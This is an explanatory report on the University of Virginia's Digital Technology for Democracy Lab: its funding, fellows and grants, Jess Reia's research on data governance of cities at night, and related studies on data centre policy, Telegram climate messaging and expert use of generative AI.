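# The Digital Technology for Democracy Lab at the University of Virginia and Jess Reia's Work in It

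## Who runs the lab, who pays for it and what Jess Reia's role is

The Digital Technology for Democracy Lab (DTD Lab) is a research group at the University of Virginia (UVA), a public university in Charlottesville. Its members study how digital technology, including artificial intelligence, strengthens or weakens democratic institutions. They publish research, train younger scholars, give grants to colleagues and hold public events. According to the lab's *About* page, UVA's Karsh Institute of Democracy administers the lab, and UVA pays for it through its Grand Challenges Research Initiatives, which make large investments in research across the university's schools.

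Jess Reia, an assistant professor of data science and public policy, is one of eight faculty co-leads who jointly steer the lab. University labs usually belong to a single professor, so people who first read about this one in a biography of Reia may wrongly assume it is Reia's. The Social Science Research Council's *Jess Reia* profile can add to this confusion because it uses "a faculty lead" where UVA writes "faculty co-lead".

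Laurent Dubois, a historian of Haiti and the French Caribbean, directs the lab. Dubois signs *Support Our Work*, an appeal for donations, as founding director. The appeal compares digital technology with the printing press, radio and television, earlier changes in communication that contributed to political upheaval. Dubois is on sabbatical in the academic year 2026-27, and two other co-leads are co-directors for that year: Mona Kasra, an artist who works with digital media, and Andrew Mondschein, who studies urban transport. The DTD Lab's *People* page lists the remaining co-leads as Lauren Bridges and David Nemer of media studies, Steven L. Johnson of the commerce school, Mona Sloane of data science and media studies, and Reia.

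Aynne Kokas, who studies media and technology relations between China and the United States, and Bertrall Ross, a law professor, were co-leads from 2023 to 2025. None of the eight current co-leads holds a post in law, computer science or political science, so the lab reaches those fields mainly through its affiliates, fellows and grant recipients.

The best guide to what a co-lead does is a job advertisement, the University of Virginia's *Digital Technology for Democracy Postdoctoral Research Fellow* (2025). It assigns seven co-leads (all but Dubois) to judge the applications and then mentor the fellows. Applicants say whom they would like to work with, and each fellow gets one or two mentors. Reia therefore has an equal say with six colleagues in whose work the lab supports.

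### Jess Reia's career

Reia took a degree in public policy at the University of São Paulo because they liked the idea of working with governments to improve policies and laws, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Meet Professor and Free Culture Activist Jess Reia*. From 2011 to 2019 they worked at the Center for Technology and Society, a research centre at FGV Law School in Rio de Janeiro. There they studied how Brazilian cities regulate and buy "smart city" technology, meaning the sensors, cameras and data systems that cities use to run services. They then moved to McGill University in Montreal, and from 2020 to 2022 sat on the first night council of MTL 24/24, a local nightlife organisation. According to McGill University's *2020–2021 BMO Postoctoral Fellow* profile, they were concerned that people discussed the city at night and the smart city separately, and that hardly anyone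 had data on the night-time economy. Reia joined UVA in 2021, two years before the university announced the initiative that became the lab, so much of their work on cities at night was done independently of it. Their largest recent award is also separate from the lab. In 2025 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, chose Reia from more than 300 nominees as one of 26 Andrew Carnegie Fellows, with a stipend of $200,000 for up to two years. According to the UVA School of Data Science's *Jess Reia Selected as a 2025 Andrew Carnegie Fellow*, the money is for a project on how digital technologies feed polarization around gender identity in the United States.

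Two terms recur throughout. *Data governance* means the rules and practices that decide who collects data, about whom, who may use it and for what. If a city logs noise complaints against bars, for example, someone has to decide whether residents or the police can read the log and how long complainants' addresses stay in it. *Digital rights* are human rights as they apply to digital systems, such as privacy, data protection and free expression. A facial recognition camera outside a nightclub can identify people who only walked past, which raises a privacy question whether or not anyone commits a crime. In *Contribution écrite*, a submission to the City of Montreal about its nightlife policy, Reia (2024) gave facial recognition as an example and warned that surveillance technology comes with a promise of safety in exchange for privacy and often leads to discrimination.

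### How the lab began

UVA announced the Karsh Institute in 2021, before the lab existed, with a $50 million lead gift from Martha and Bruce Karsh. It was meant to get the university's many existing democracy centres to work together. Jim Ryan, then UVA's president, said in USA Today's *American Democracy is in Danger. Here’s How Universities Can Help Protect It* (2021) that the institute would be "nonpartisan, public-facing and impact-oriented", and that the university would put $100 million in all into studying, teaching and promoting democracy. He also wanted scholars to present what they learned in a form policymakers and the public could use.

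Siva Vaidhyanathan, a professor of media studies at the university, told the local paper C-VILLE Weekly that the institute might turn into a "mealy-mouthed, mediocre forum" about getting along better. The weekly's *Democracy dialogues* (2021) traces his worry to Ryan's introductory words, which left him afraid that the president cared more about a safe space than about the truth. The institute had no programme yet (its first director, Melody Barnes, was to spend the summer drafting one), and the DTD Lab did not exist, so the remark is not evidence about the lab. It does raise a fair question about any group whose main work is convening people, which is whether the meetings lead to findings somebody could dispute.

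Vaidhyanathan later helped shape what became the lab. By early 2023 UVA was looking for topics for its next round of Grand Challenges funding and had appointed a six-member steering committee on digital technology and democracy, chaired by Dubois and including Vaidhyanathan and Ross. On February 24, 2023, the university held a forum for researchers. The agenda, the University of Virginia's *Grand Challenges Digital Technology and Democracy* (2023), listed three questions for them: what the most urgent problem was, which research would help most in understanding it, and how UVA could strengthen its own work. Small groups then discussed elections and trust, public participation, and law and policy. Three of the five panellists (Johnson, Kasra and Nemer) later became co-leads. Reia was on neither the panel nor the committee.

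The committee would write a white paper recommending areas of focus, and the university's leaders would then decide where to build research capacity through hiring, equipment and seed money. The organisers stated that the process was not a grant competition.

The decision came on June 1, 2023. *Grand Challenges To Fight Cancer in Rural Va., Support Youth Mental Health, Democracy* (Teahan, 2023), an announcement from the university's news service, reports that the whole round totaled $100 million, about half of it for digital technology and society, and describes the Grand Challenges as independent of state funding. The democracy initiative was to focus first on how AI would shape elections in the United States and abroad. Dubois argued that technology companies and policymakers were making decisions that affect the public "behind the scenes", and wanted to bring the two groups together and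 influence those decisions. The University of Virginia's *Digital Technology and Society* page explains that the same $50 million also covers an initiative on technology and young people's development.

That autumn UVA approved the lab's own budget of $7.5 million for January 2024 to December 2028, an average of $1.5 million a year. The budget is 15% of the sum announced for digital technology and society.

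### What the 2023 plan promised

The summary of the approved plan in the University of Virginia's *SIF201 Grand Challenge Research Investment Phase 2* is a pitch, and much of it is too lofty to check. But it commits the university to two programmes that are concrete enough to judge later work against.

One is a postdoctoral fellowship programme for researchers who have finished a doctorate but do not yet have a permanent post. UVA would bring them to Charlottesville from many disciplines, pair them with faculty mentors and have them meet regularly. The planners hoped for scholarly publications, public writing and work "with policy implications". Most of this is easy to verify by checking whether the fellows came and published.

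The other, the Technology and Democracy Exchange, is harder to deliver. It would bring in people from technology companies and government to work with academics, in formats ranging from a half-day workshop to an intensive session of one to two weeks. Its first year would concentrate on the possible effects of AI. The approved summary does not mention elections, which were the first focus in June. The stated goal is a sustained effect on how industry and government "think and act". To show that, the lab would need a company or an agency that did something differently afterwards, and a well-attended public lecture or a workshop of professors would not be enough.

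### The fellows

The lab started recruiting before its budget began. Nemer (2023) posted the first call, *We are hiring a Postdoc*, to an email list for digital humanities scholars on October 26, 2023. Five fellows joined for 2024-26, five for 2025-27 and six for 2026-28. That makes sixteen in all, eleven of whom are in post during the current academic year.

According to the October 2025 advertisement, a fellow earns $65,000 a year and has another $5,000 a year for research. The two years are formally two one-year appointments, and the second depends on a review in the ninth month. In that review, the supervisor judges the rigour of the research, the fellow's ability to collaborate and work efficiently, and "commitment to shared values". Fellows pursue their own projects but must also give the lab some time, through seminars and joint products such as white papers.

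The advertisement invites applicants from nearly every discipline, from drama to health sciences, and the lab has chosen people who work on very different subjects. Jun Yuan, a data scientist in the 2025 cohort, works on ways for people without technical training to audit machine-learning models. Nicole West Bassoff, of the same cohort, is comparing local political conflicts over data centres in several countries. In the newest cohort, Cella Sum plans to write a policy toolkit on data centres with residents, unions and officials, while Josh Brew is studying how streaming platforms and AI tools affect disabled musicians. Lizhen Zhao studies e-commerce in rural China. With sixteen people working on nearly as many subjects, the lab will produce varied work but is less likely to gather much evidence on any one question.

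The first cohort has finished, and the lab still lists all five members as research affiliates. Three are now professors: Maria Lungu at Kennesaw State University, Megan Wiessner at the University of Richmond, and Yasmin Curzi at FGV Law School, where Curzi also does research at Reia's former centre. That is a decent start for a programme meant to train the next generation of scholars, though five people are too few to judge it by.

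The lab has also tried fellowships for people outside universities. An earlier description from the Karsh Institute of Democracy mentions a "practitioner program" alongside the postdoctoral one. The only practitioner on the current roster is Khari Johnson, a technology reporter at the news organisation CalMatters, who was a fellow in 2024-25. A journalist suits a lab that wants to reach the public, but the plan referred to industry and government.

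### The grants

The lab later added grants for UVA faculty to the plan's two programmes. It began with the Karsh Institute of Democracy's *Digital Technology for Democracy Lab Seed Grant Program 2025–2026*, which offered small and large seed grants to fund the early stage of a project, so that researchers could go on to win larger sums elsewhere. By mid-2026 the lab also had an AI & Democracy grant, for research on the social and political effects of institutions building AI into their work. The DTD Lab's *Grant Program* page, which carries the call for 2027, lists only the two seed grants, with new maximum amounts.

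| Kind of grant | 2025-26 call | As of July 2026 | 2027 call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small seed grant | $15,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| Large seed grant | $40,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| AI & Democracy grant | not offered | $50,000, with a possible $50,000 for a second year | not listed |

Seed grants last one year, and recipients report after six months and again at the end. In the first round, the final report could be no longer than two pages. Recipients in that round could not spend the money on summer salaries and had to return anything unspent to the lab. Only tenured and tenure-track professors could lead projects then, but any UVA faculty member can lead one for 2027.

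The DTD Lab announced two seed grants and three AI & Democracy grants for 2026-27. The projects range from a sculptural installation to a study of AI and jobs. Johnson, a co-lead, is on one of the winning teams. A faculty committee judged the applications in the first round, and the call for that round did not name the committee's members.

### Where the money goes, and when it stops

If all eleven current fellows are on the advertised terms, their salaries and research money total $770,000 a year before benefits, about half of the lab's average annual budget of $1.5 million. The five faculty grants for 2026-27 could cost at most $230,000 in their first year under the July 2026 ceilings. On these figures, the DTD Lab is mainly a fellowship programme, so its fellows' work is the first place to look for results.

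The lab also accepts private gifts, and sends people who give $500 or more a soccer scarf with the word "Democracy" on it. Its main funding runs out in December 2028. The 2026 cohort should finish in summer 2028, but any fellows who started in August 2027 on the same two-year terms would have more than half a year left when the money ends. The 2025 advertisement already made the posts dependent on funding.

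## Jess Reia's research on data and the governance of cities at night

Official data about cities mostly describe the day and include little about clubs, night-shift workers or informal trades such as street vending. This gap became a practical problem in 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic shut nightlife down. Reia (2025) recounts in *Invisible data in night-time governance* that one of the most common complaints in Montreal was that nobody had reliable figures to work out the losses or plan a recovery.

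Reia gives two reasons for the gap. First, authorities have long treated the night as a time of crime and vice, so much of what survives about it is in police files, inquiries into public morals and crime reporting. Early historians of LGBTQ nightlife had to search police records to find out where people met. Second, nightlife consists largely of one-off events. Short-lived magazines used to list them, and the apps that now do so delete old entries.

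The people who most need better information work in *night-time governance*, the regulation and support of city life after dark, including noise, transport, work and culture. More than 60 cities now have an official or a body for it. The official, often called a night mayor, typically mediates between residents, venues and the police. Reia thinks these cities should accept many kinds of evidence besides statistics. Reia also thinks cities should deliberately leave some people and places out of the data, and holding both views causes most of the difficulty in Reia's work.

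### Data in the Dark

At the lab, Reia studies how community organisations and local governments in Mexico City, Montreal and Washington DC use technology to collect, archive and process data about the night. According to the lab's *Data in the Dark* page, the project covers "human-centered" data, such as spreadsheets, maps, informal archives, nightlife guides and oral history, and "machine-centered" data from sensors, surveillance and AI systems. Reia's partners are Will Straw, an emeritus professor of urban media studies at McGill University, and two Mexican scholars of nightlife, Alejandro Mercado-Celis and Yolanda Macías.

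The planned outputs are scholarly publications, open datasets and a report. So far the lab lists one publication from the project and no dataset or report. In spring 2026, the project won a grant from UVA's Center for Global Inquiry and Innovation (CGII). CGII's *Data in the Dark* announcement adds another goal, an International Observatory for the Night-time Economy. A 2021 consultation report for Montreal, which Reia co-wrote, had already recommended an "Observatory of the Night". London already runs such an observatory, which combines existing government data into measures of how lively, safe and livable the city is after dark.

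In *Synthetic Nights*, published in the journal *Mediapolis* in September 2026, Reia asks whether algorithms can understand the night if it is barely seen. Reia argues that machine learning reaches its limits in the "opacities and refusals" of life at night, and calls for a wider definition of data in response.

Refusals are the harder part of that. A city can send someone to count the people waiting for a bus at three in the morning, but if it does not know about an unlicensed party, that is probably because the organisers did not want it to. A more capable AI model will not fix this by itself, since nobody recorded the information. But AI models can now get through old magazines, photographs and interview transcripts far faster than a researcher can. This makes Reia's human-centered material easier to use, but it also helps someone else work out where a hidden venue is.

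### What happened in Montreal

Most of these ideas come from fieldwork that Reia did in Montreal between mid-2019 and mid-2022, before the lab existed. The Mellon Foundation and a McGill fellowship paid for it. Reia (2022) presented an early version, *Data for the Night*, at a conference on data and policy, and the full article followed in 2025. Reia interviewed people involved in nightlife policy, observed the policy being designed, and read laws and policy documents. Reia also drew on their two years on MTL 24/24's night council.

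In 2020 the city appointed a Commissioner of Noise and Night, Déborah Delaunay, and one of the first tasks was an inventory of all available data about nightlife. Delaunay then set up working groups and asked for focus groups with residents, artists and young people. Reia sat on the working group for spaces and mobility. The 2021 report on the focus groups included a request that the city allow access to its data on the night.

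The city never released most of the information it gathered in this process. Delaunay left soon after the consultations, and the policy stalled until 2023. The 18-page draft that appeared in January 2024 had one short paragraph on data, about collecting and archiving it. It did not mention open data, which anyone may freely use and share. Reia and others sent in comments. The June 2024 version added a brief mention of the need for data on cultural practices, mobility and noise.

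The account's strength is that Reia saw this from the inside, but they were also criticising a city that had not followed their advice. The article does not give the city's reasons for withholding the data. It also does not give the number of interviews or quote any of them, so it is hard to tell which conclusions come from the fieldwork and which from the literature. Reia did put the supporting data in a public repository.

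In 2020 Reia, Straw and Anouk Bélanger wrote a portrait of Montreal's nightlife for the city, including its "informal nights". They wanted officials to understand these scenes, but a map of them could have led to a crackdown, so they described the scenes without mapping the places or giving details that would identify them. Reia uses the term *data invisibilities* for this tension between being visible and staying out of official counts. Sex workers, LGBTQ people, people in precarious jobs and homeless people have the most reason to fear that the police will see them.

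### Four kinds of evidence

In *The Boundaries of Evidence-based Policymaking for Night-time Governance*, Reia (2026) tries to work out what else a city should accept as evidence when official data are so poor. The article appeared in *Sociológica México*, in an issue with a special section on the night, edited by Mercado-Celis and Macías.

*Evidence-based policymaking* means basing public decisions on systematic information about what works. The term seems to have caught on in Britain under Tony Blair's government, which wanted to appear to be taking ideology out of policy. Reia thinks governments have since come to treat large-scale statistics as the most reliable form of evidence, and perhaps the only one. Reia's main example is a US federal commission that in 2017 used "evidence" as shorthand for information from statistical activities. Reia objects that official numbers are also made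 by people, and for political reasons, and cites recent fights over the census in Brazil and the United States.

The article has three questions:

1. What has counted as evidence in governing the urban night over the last 30 years?
2. How do cities now use big and small data for it?
3. What would night studies and night policy gain from a wider definition of evidence?

Reia answers the first by sorting the evidence into four categories.

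| Category | What it covers | One of Reia's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Studies, consultations and strategies by city governments and bodies close to them | Bogotá's 225-page report on its night, from 2019 |
| Qualitative research | Ethnography, interviews, oral history, case studies and archives | A study of do-it-yourself venues in Malmö, which official efforts rarely count |
| Data | Open data, surveys, complaints, event listings, sensors and mobility data | Berlin's Clubkataster, a map that helps protect venues from displacement |
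| Multistakeholder engagement | What a city learns by dealing with businesses, residents, police, advocates and other cities | The 24-Hour Cities Network, which Mastercard supports |

The event listings are the least obvious entry. Straw calls such guides, catalogues and weekly magazines "inventorial media", because their main purpose is to list what is on. A run of old issues could show which clubs a district had and roughly when they disappeared, even though nobody printed them as statistics.

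Reia says that the categories overlap, which is a minor problem. A bigger one is that engagement is a way of getting evidence rather than a kind of evidence. Reia counts lobbying among the things that contribute to informed governance. A lobby group may well know things that the city does not, but it also has a reason to leave some of them out. Reia offers no test for how far to trust a source, in this category or the other three, so an official could use the framework to list sources but not to choose between them when they disagree.

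Some of the examples also weaken the complaint about statistics. As London's night czar, Amy Lamé held "night surgeries", going out to meet residents, businesses, councillors and night workers, and the findings later informed the city's plans. Bogotá's report covered health, culture and safety as well as the economy. These governments were already using much more than numbers. The narrow definition Reia criticizes fits the American commission better than the night mayors.

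The article concludes that governing the night requires a broad notion of evidence, which brings many people and institutions into the decisions. It also concludes that qualitative research and *citizen-generated data* (information that people or communities collect themselves, outside official statistics) should be foundations of night policy rather than extras.

### An example: noise complaints

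Reia names complaints as an underexplored source but does not work through a case. Suppose a city has logged 200 noise complaints about one street of bars, and a councillor wants to make the bars close at midnight.

The log would normally record the time, address and nature of each complaint, so the councillor could use it to learn when the noise is worst and which doors it comes from. It would not record people who heard the same noise and did not call. Some of them may not have minded, and others may not have known whom to call or may have preferred not to deal with the authorities. Two hundred complaints could come from 200 households or from five. Reia cites an analysis of Toronto's complaint line in The Local, a Toronto publication, whose headline is that complaints there reflect wealth and civic engagement. If this street is similar, the log partly measures who is used to being listened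 to.

If a venue map like Berlin's included opening dates, the councillor could see whether the bars or the flats came first. The map might also show that this street has the only venues for miles, in which case closing them early would send the crowd elsewhere or home.

Interviews would reach people who appear in neither source. Bar staff could say whether the noise comes from the music or from customers waiting for taxis. If it comes from the customers, an earlier closing time might just move the noise to midnight. A neighbour who works nights might say that the morning deliveries are worse.

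Together these would give the councillor a much better picture than the log alone, and I think this is the strongest argument for Reia's framework. They would not settle how much sleep the neighbours should lose for the sake of the bars. Reia hopes structured talks among the parties will deal with these trade-offs. That may be right, but the people who attend such talks are often the same ones who file complaints.

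### Did Reia test the framework?

Reia lists "an exploratory qualitative analysis of municipal open datasets" among the methods of the 2026 article, but the article does not name any of the datasets or report what the analysis found. The Spanish abstract describes the study of open data as quantitative, while the English one has "qualitative". Reia also does not apply the whole framework to any one city, and uses Bogotá, London and Montreal to illustrate individual categories.

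This matters most for the claim that the night is underrepresented in urban datasets. For that, Reia mainly cites their own 2025 article, which draws on Montreal and on other people's research and does not count datasets either. The claim is plausible, and the experience of 2020 supports it for one city. It would also be fairly easy to check by going through the open-data portals of the three cities in Data in the Dark, noting which datasets record the hour and what they cover between ten at night and six in the morning. The open datasets that the project has promised could serve this purpose.

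For now, the framework is best read as a checklist of places to look for evidence. It does not show that cities which use all four kinds of evidence make better decisions about the night. To show that, Reia would need to compare cities, or at least follow one decision that the extra evidence changed.

### What worries Reia about big data

Reia's answer to the second question, how cities use data now, is mostly critical. Cities are buying sensors, dashboards and AI systems that are supposed to show them everything in real time, and Reia groups the problems under three headings.

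*Representation* is about who is in the data. Cities built most of their data systems for the daytime, and a model trained on records that omit or misdescribe a community will be wrong about that community. Reia acknowledges that the examples given, such as biased welfare algorithms in the Netherlands, are unrelated to the night.

Digital rights matter at night because some people are more vulnerable than others during those hours. Reia wants privacy protection, transparency about surveillance, and a say for affected communities. The 2025 article goes further and rejects the use of facial recognition and predictive systems to control people at night.

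*Infrastructure* is about the physical effects of data centres, which use a lot of power and water and make noise. Reia wants local governments to consider the people nearby before data centres expand. This concern has the least to do with nightlife, because a city's records of its bars are a tiny part of the demand for computing, and it would apply equally to data about schools.

Reia's most concrete case against big data is an opinion article about automatic licence plate readers, *AI systems are enabling mass surveillance in the US*, which Live Science republished from The Conversation. These roadside cameras photograph passing vehicles and record the plate and the time. AI software can then match a plate with a list of wanted vehicles and alert the police. Reia reports that few peer-reviewed studies have examined whether this works. Those that exist find little evidence that the cameras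 reduce violent crime, though the cameras seem to help solve car thefts.

Reia worries more that a city can buy the cameras for one purpose and others can use the records for another. US Customs and Border Protection gained access to more than 80,000 cameras made by Flock Safety, one of the biggest suppliers. In 2025, authorities in Texas used Flock's data in an abortion investigation. The company told NPR that each customer alone decides who sees its data, but NPR found that many city officials had not realised how widely they were sharing it. The United States has no federal law like the European Union's data protection regulation to limit such sharing.

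At least 20 Virginia localities stopped using Flock cameras between July and November 2026, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Q&A* on license plate readers. Charlottesville, where the lab is based, ended its contract with one operator after a one-year trial of ten devices. I know of no evidence that connects these decisions with Reia's article.

### Services or surveillance

The plate readers show why being counted is risky, but being left out of the data is also harmful. A city that doesn't know how many people work at night has little reason to run buses for them. Reia argues that communities should collect some of the data themselves to complement big data, and that each city should have a night-time data strategy based on human rights.

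Reia's longest study of people who collect their own data is about street performers. Reia's book *Urban Music Governance* (2025) is about buskers in more than one country who take data collection, laws and policymaking into their own hands. Busking is a good test of citizen data because it leaves few official records apart from the rules against it. LGBTQ people also collect their own data, using online maps to record their experiences of a place. The United Nations Statistical Commission has recognised the value of citizen data, and guidelines now exist for using it in national statistics.

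The 2025 article's rights-based framework has nine principles. Reia based it partly on the work of the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights, a network that Amsterdam, Barcelona and New York started in 2018. The principles include open data, privacy, climate justice and digital literacy, and Reia presents them as a first attempt for cities to adapt.

The first two principles can conflict. Anyone can use open data, including the police and a landlord who wants to evict a tenant. Privacy may require the city to keep the same data closed or never collect it. Reia wants both and does not say which should take priority. They write that many night-time activities "are not, or should not be, counted", but do not explain how a city should decide which ones.

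It is also unclear who would speak for a community. Reia mentions data trusts, in which people state how they want others to use their data and appoint a trustee to carry out their wishes. That could work for a buskers' association with a list of members. It is harder to imagine for everyone who sleeps rough in a city, or for a music scene whose members disagree about whether they want attention. Community data will also not always favour the people Reia wants to protect. Neighbours who log a club's noise on their phones are producing citizen-generated data too, and Reia lists noise among the things that such reporting tools can document. A residents' group may have more time to collect this data than the bar staff do.

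Judging by the Montreal map, which is still the best guide, Reia would describe a scene in general terms and leave out the addresses. That is sensible when the city is writing a general policy and the main danger is a raid. It would not help a venue whose building a developer wants to demolish, because the city cannot protect a place it does not know exists.

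## The lab's empirical studies, policy database and funded projects

Lauren Bridges, the co-lead who studies digital infrastructure, tracks what governments have done about data centres, which worry Reia. Several other members have quantitative projects. The lab's news page announces such work whether the lab ran it or only employs one of the authors, so the credit needs checking each time.

### Counting data centre rules

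*The State of Data Center Policy in the United States* (Bridges, 2026) presents the first results of the Data Center Policy Database, a review of more than 700 federal, state and local policies. Bridges, who leads the project, credits it to UVA's DIGS Lab, not the DTD Lab. The DTD Lab also lists a project on the same subject led by Bridges, and it announced the results. It is not clear how the two labs divide the work or the cost.

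Bridges's examples of policies include laws in force, pending bills, failed bills and local zoning rules, so developers do not have to obey all 700. The database includes failed bills because the lab, according to its *Mapping the Evolution of Data Center Policies* page, wants lawmakers to learn from earlier attempts. In Virginia, many people fear that households will pay for power lines that only data centres need. Two bills that would have explicitly restricted how utilities recover such costs failed in 2026, but two companion bills passed. These direct utilities to work out cost recovery rates for customers that use more than 25 megawatts. A legislator in another state could compare the texts to see which version passed.

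Bridges describes a shift from offering incentives for data centres to restricting them. States that once competed for data centres with tax breaks are now debating whether to end those breaks. Counties such as Loudoun and Fairfax in Virginia used to let developers build "by right", meaning without special permission, but now require a permit, which can involve noise studies and public hearings. Some towns have gone further and removed data centres from their lists of permitted uses. Some states are starting to override local preferences or set their own standards.

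The examples are good, but Bridges does not say how many of the 700 policies restrict data centres, how many encourage them or how many became law. The article also leaves out how the team finds its entries, so it is hard to check whether the "sharp pivot" of 2025-26 reflects a change in policy or a search that favoured recent bills.

Bridges quantifies only one trend, the rise of moratoriums, which pause new construction while officials write rules. Bridges counts at least 20 proposals since 2025, including ones in DeKalb County, Georgia, and Norton, Ohio. Maine's legislature approved a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a project that the town of Jay wanted.

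Other counts are much higher. S&P Global cites one by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) surveyed moratoriums on renewable energy and battery storage as well as data centres. The accompanying page, *Known gaps and limitations*, gives the totals.

| Count | Date | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | June 2026 | Proposed data centre moratoriums at all levels of government since 2025 | At least 20 |
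| Bipartisan Policy Center | July 2026 | Local data centre moratoriums | 54 |
| Bommarito | April 2026 | Moratoriums on data centres, renewable energy and battery storage | 223, about 130 of them from 2025-26 |

Bridges has the lowest figure despite including proposals and all levels of government. Some of the 54 may date from the eight weeks after the article appeared. But Bommarito found that governments were adopting, extending or replacing moratoriums almost weekly, and at that rate eight weeks would explain only a small part of the gap. So "at least 20" is evidence that moratoriums have spread to many kinds of places, but not a reliable estimate of how many there are.

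A growing number of other trackers also cover this field. In August 2026, Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) described one from the National League of Cities, which is not exhaustive either. The UVA database can add the most by covering failed bills and state proposals on electricity rates, water and secrecy, which the other counts leave out.

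It will also need frequent updates. In June New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on data centres of 20 megawatts or more, and Bisnow reported that it was still waiting for the governor's signature. In October Virginia state senator Russet Perry proposed a three-year halt to local approvals and state permits for data centres, starting in July 2027 (Krishnan, 2026, *Virginia Democratic Senator Proposes Statewide 3-Year Data Center Moratorium*).

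A database of rules cannot show how much water and energy data centres use. No national register records this use, utilities often treat a customer's demand as confidential, and until recently many authorities classed data centres as warehouses. In Botetourt County, Virginia, the public learned only after a legal battle over disclosure that a proposed Google site might use between 2 and 8 million gallons of water a day. Bridges found several states considering bans on the non-disclosure agreements that developers use to keep such figures private.

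### What people say in Pennsylvania

*The AI Factory*, a report on data centres in Pennsylvania, offers qualitative evidence on the same dispute. Cella Sum, one of the lab's new postdoctoral fellows, co-wrote it. According to the DTD Lab's summary, the report argues that data centres are a lightning rod for very different communities that want both prosperity and power, and a weak point for the corporations that build them.

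The research seems to belong to Data & Society, a non-profit research institute, rather than the lab. The institute's researchers said in New Internationalist that they had spent a year and a half studying how data centres and the related power plants change Pennsylvania's communities. According to Data & Society's *The Hidden Costs of AI*, a full report on the findings was due in late 2026. Sum was already publishing with the institute in April, before the new fellowships began.

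The researchers visited places where an older industry had closed or shrunk. One was Homer City, about 50 miles east of Pittsburgh, where the state's largest coal-fired power plant closed in 2023. Data & Society's *Data as Destiny in the Steel City* reports that developers plan a 3,200-acre data centre campus there, powered by natural gas. The researchers also visited Bethlehem, whose steelworks made beams for the Golden Gate Bridge. One of them told Lawfare that the project looks at how investors promise such towns a renaissance.

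The database cannot capture this, because a zoning vote records a town's refusal but not whether residents feared for their water, distrusted the developer or wanted a better deal. Site visits, however, cannot show what share of Pennsylvanians holds any of these views. Data & Society also argues that Pennsylvania is a "signal" for the rest of the country and not an outlier. Fieldwork in one state cannot establish that, though Bridges's examples from Georgia, Michigan and Missouri make it more believable.

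In *Pennsylvania's Power*, Sum and Woluchem (2026) oppose state laws that would take decisions about AI infrastructure away from local governments. They argue that bypassing local authority harms communities, and propose a framework that gives residents and municipal leaders a real part in the decisions. Local control does not always mean opposition to data centres, since the vetoed state pause in Maine would have overruled a town that wanted one.

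### Climate messages on Telegram

The study closest to being the lab's own is about extremists on Telegram, a messaging platform with little moderation. The DTD Lab attributes it to its "research team" of UVA graduate Diego DiMattina, postdoc Andre Sobral and co-lead David Nemer. The article reports no funding, and its acknowledgments include the staff of the lab and the Karsh Institute, so the lab probably contributed people's time rather than money.

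In *Amplifying the storm*, DiMattina, Sobral and Nemer (2026) asked which sources right-wing extremist Telegram channels draw on when they discuss the climate, whether climate messages travel further than others, and how much of the traffic looks coordinated. They found eight channels by keyword, then followed shared content and Telegram's recommendations to find more. This gave them 116 active public channels and 586,189 messages from August 24, 2024 to March 3, 2025, a period that includes Hurricanes Helene and Milton and the January 2025 California wildfires.

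A keyword search found 13,173 messages about the climate, just over 2% of the total. These messages had a 40% higher forwarding rate than the rest. They peaked at 9.38% of all messages during the hurricanes and 3.85% during the fires, and rarely exceeded 2% outside the disasters. Climate messages linked to much the same places as the other messages, chiefly Telegram itself, X, the video site Rumble, conspiracy sites and right-leaning news. The authors conclude that climate denial on Telegram uses extremists' existing network rather than a separate one.

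The keywords select messages by topic, not by whether they are false. In the check of the keyword list, a message counted as correctly classified if it dealt with a natural disaster or commented on a body such as FEMA, the federal disaster agency, so an accurate evacuation notice would qualify. Even by this standard, about one in five of the selected messages was not about the climate. The selection method also partly produces the peaks, because people mention hurricanes more during hurricanes. The article still calls all the selected messages "climate disinformation". Its only support for that label is an exploratory reading of the coordinated messages, which included claims that somebody was controlling the weather.

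To infer coordination, the researchers looked for identical or nearly identical text in at least two channels within 24 hours. To find near copies, they weighted each word in a message, giving more weight to words that were frequent in that message and rare in the others. They then compared the weights of each pair of messages on a scale from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same mix of words) and flagged pairs that scored at least 0.85. Finally, they checked whether anyone had used Telegram's forward button, the normal way to pass a message on.

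| Type | Pattern within 24 hours | Share of climate messages |
|---|---|---|
| Pure coordinated | Copies in different channels, none of them forwarded | 20.7% |
| Mixed | Copies in different channels, at least one of them forwarded | 18.5% |
| Organic | Everything else | 60.8% |

Two thirds of the pure group were exact copies. DiMattina and colleagues think this suggests bots, but one person pasting each post into three channels would also produce this pattern, as would strangers copying the same headline. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot confirm anyone's intent or the degree of automation, and that a few very active accounts may be responsible for most of it.

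A more serious problem is that the paper applies this test only to the climate messages. If a fifth of the posts about immigration or elections are also pasted copies, the result describes how these channels always work and has little to do with the climate. The replication materials are in a public repository, so others could check this.

The study measures what channels posted, not what readers believed or did. As evidence that such posts can matter, the authors note that FEMA stopped going door to door during Hurricane Helene after threats to its staff. They want all platforms to look for coordinated posting during declared disasters, but admit that this monitoring could itself feed conspiracy theories.

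### Expert users of AI and young investors

Generative AI tools, which produce text or images on request, often give professionals answers that are too generic to use. Developers have tried to fix this by collecting more context, including documents, past conversations, calendars and even the state of a device's battery. In *Context Collapse*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2026) argue that this approach misunderstands what context is. Mona Sloane, a co-lead, is one of the paper's six authors, and the DTD Lab reported it as a member's preprint. Three of the other authors worked at the chipmaker Intel during the research or still do.

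The researchers interviewed 15 people in the United States and Canada, chosen from 235 eligible volunteers on a recruitment website. The group included a radiologist, an accountant, a pharmacist and a dog trainer who is also a musician. Twelve were men. Each described how they used AI and demonstrated or shared an example. The researchers then labelled passages in the transcripts, grouped the labels into 13 categories and reviewed the interviews again using those categories.

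Developers use "context" to mean data that a program can add to a request, but the participants also meant the project they were on, the person who would read the result and their own taste. One asked for restaurants that were not a "tourist trap", which means different things to different people. To deal with this, people kept separate conversations for separate jobs, or used AI where a rough answer would do. A corporate research analyst asks for eight sentences and cuts them to the two or three a newsletter needs. The radiologist uses ChatGPT to list possible diagnoses in an unusual case, then looks them up elsewhere.

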